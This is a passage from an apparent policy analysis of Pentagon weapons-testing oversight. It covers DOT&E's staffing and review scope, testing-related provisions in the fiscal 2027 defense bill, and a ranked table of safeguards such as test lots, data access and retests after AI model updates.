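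In June 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to provide some form of oversight for middle-tier programs and others outside the major category, such as classified ones. GAO also asked whether DOT&E has enough authority over its own staffing to provide the oversight Congress expects, and whether the department should give DOT&E more secure rooms and build its own store of digital test data instead of depending on a contractor's.

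The cost would be modest. In early 2026 DOT&E had nearly four programs for each civilian position. At that ratio, it would need about 25 more positions to cover the 95 or so middle-tier programs it does not oversee. Even at $300,000 a position, that would cost $7.5 million a year, less than the $10.6 million Congress provided for this purpose in fiscal 2024. A harm-based rule would require fewer positions, because many of those programs could stay with the services.

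Program offices might understate the possible harm to get a lighter review, so DOT&E should be able to move a program to a higher level of review and inspect a few of the others at random. Its reviews could also add delay, so it might have 30 days to object to a test plan, after which the program could go ahead. DOT&E already reviews test plans, but matching the depth of review to possible harm across all these programs would be new, and its effect on faults is uncertain.

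### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress could write some of these safeguards into the annual defense bill, which sets policy and authorizes spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill does not itself provide most of the money, so a new testing requirement could become law without funding for the staff to carry it out.

The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier. Both disputes were mainly about the war in Iran, not testing. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step that could let the bill pass together with a stopgap spending law (Rosenberg and Rainey). No final text was public that day. If this Congress does not finish the bill before the next one begins on January 3, lawmakers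 will have to start again.

*Senate Bill 4784* (2026) and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain the committee versions from June. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains part of the House text on AI. Besides the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, several other provisions relate to the safeguards.

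| Provision | Version | Safeguard it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Store of test data and regional test hubs | House | Shared test plans |
| Test and training corridors for small drones | House | Shared test plans |
| Deputy directors for DOT&E | House | Independent review |
| No trainee pilots in the T-7 until testing and corrective actions | House | Limited fielding |
| Framework for rapid deployment of AI models | House | Retests after updates |
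| Changes to technical data rights | Senate | Access to data and models |
| "Functional bill of materials" for AI | Senate | Access to data and models |
| Change to the alternative test pathway | Senate | Shared test plans |

The T-7 provision shows that Congress is willing to tie the use of a particular aircraft to test results. It could do the same for a drone, but it can't write a separate clause for every cheap system the department buys. A bill of materials, which lists what a product contains, could help testers see which data and components a company used in an AI model, if the final definition is broad enough.

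Congress created the alternative test pathway for "new warfighting capabilities" in the fiscal 2026 defense law, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. Certain software programs and fast-moving systems may use it but are not guaranteed access, according to the defense site War on the Rocks. The Senate bill would replace a reference to "software and covered hardware" with a reference to the software acquisition route. If those words determine which programs qualify, a drone bought as hardware could lose access.

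The Senate bill would also set a new deadline. The department would have to develop eight kinds of low-cost weapons, including cruise missiles and air-defense interceptors, with flight testing and planning for initial production no later than fiscal 2030. A program that falls behind would have to fit its flight tests into whatever time remains.

Congress can enforce demands for information by withholding money. The same bill would hold back 40 percent of the travel money for the Air Force secretary's office until the Air Force submits a report on its airborne command posts. Lawmakers could do the same to obtain the missing report on DOT&E's reorganization, or to make programs publish how many systems they tested before placing their main orders.

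### Which safeguards to adopt first

The table below ranks safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they would improve testing or limit the harm from a fault, and by how easily officials could adopt them. Carry-over ranks low, despite good evidence that it reduces the September rush, because Congress would have to approve it and it would mostly affect money that does not buy weapons. The order in the middle of the table is a matter of judgment because the evidence for those safeguards is similar.

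| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence | Status | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test lot before the main order | Several program histories | Tried | Program offices |
| 2 | Access to data and models | Official guidance and cases where access was missing | Partly tried | Contracting offices |
| 3 | Testers consulted before signing | Company practice and testers' accounts | Tried, mostly in companies | Department leaders |
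| 4 | Retests after model updates | Strong technical reasons, no data on results | Partly tried | Program offices |
| 5 | Reserved test money | Documented need for retests | Conjecture | Program offices |
| 6 | Shared test plans | Drone trials and truck tests | Partly tried | DOT&E and the services |
| 7 | Fielding to a few units under limits | Early fielding is common, but its limits are poorly documented | Partly tried | The services |
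| 8 | Carry-over of operations money | Good on the rush, weak on quality | Tried in civilian agencies | Congress |
| 9 | Review scaled to possible harm | DOT&E's record, but not with this rule | Conjecture | Congress and the department |
| 10 | Exemption of test money from the cut | None | Conjecture | Congress |

The first five safeguards need no new law. Under current law, the next automatic cut comes on October 1, 2027, three months before the department expects to finish revising its acquisition policies. A short interim order from the deputy secretary could put the standard test terms into contracts before then and exempt staged purchases from the first-year spending benchmarks.
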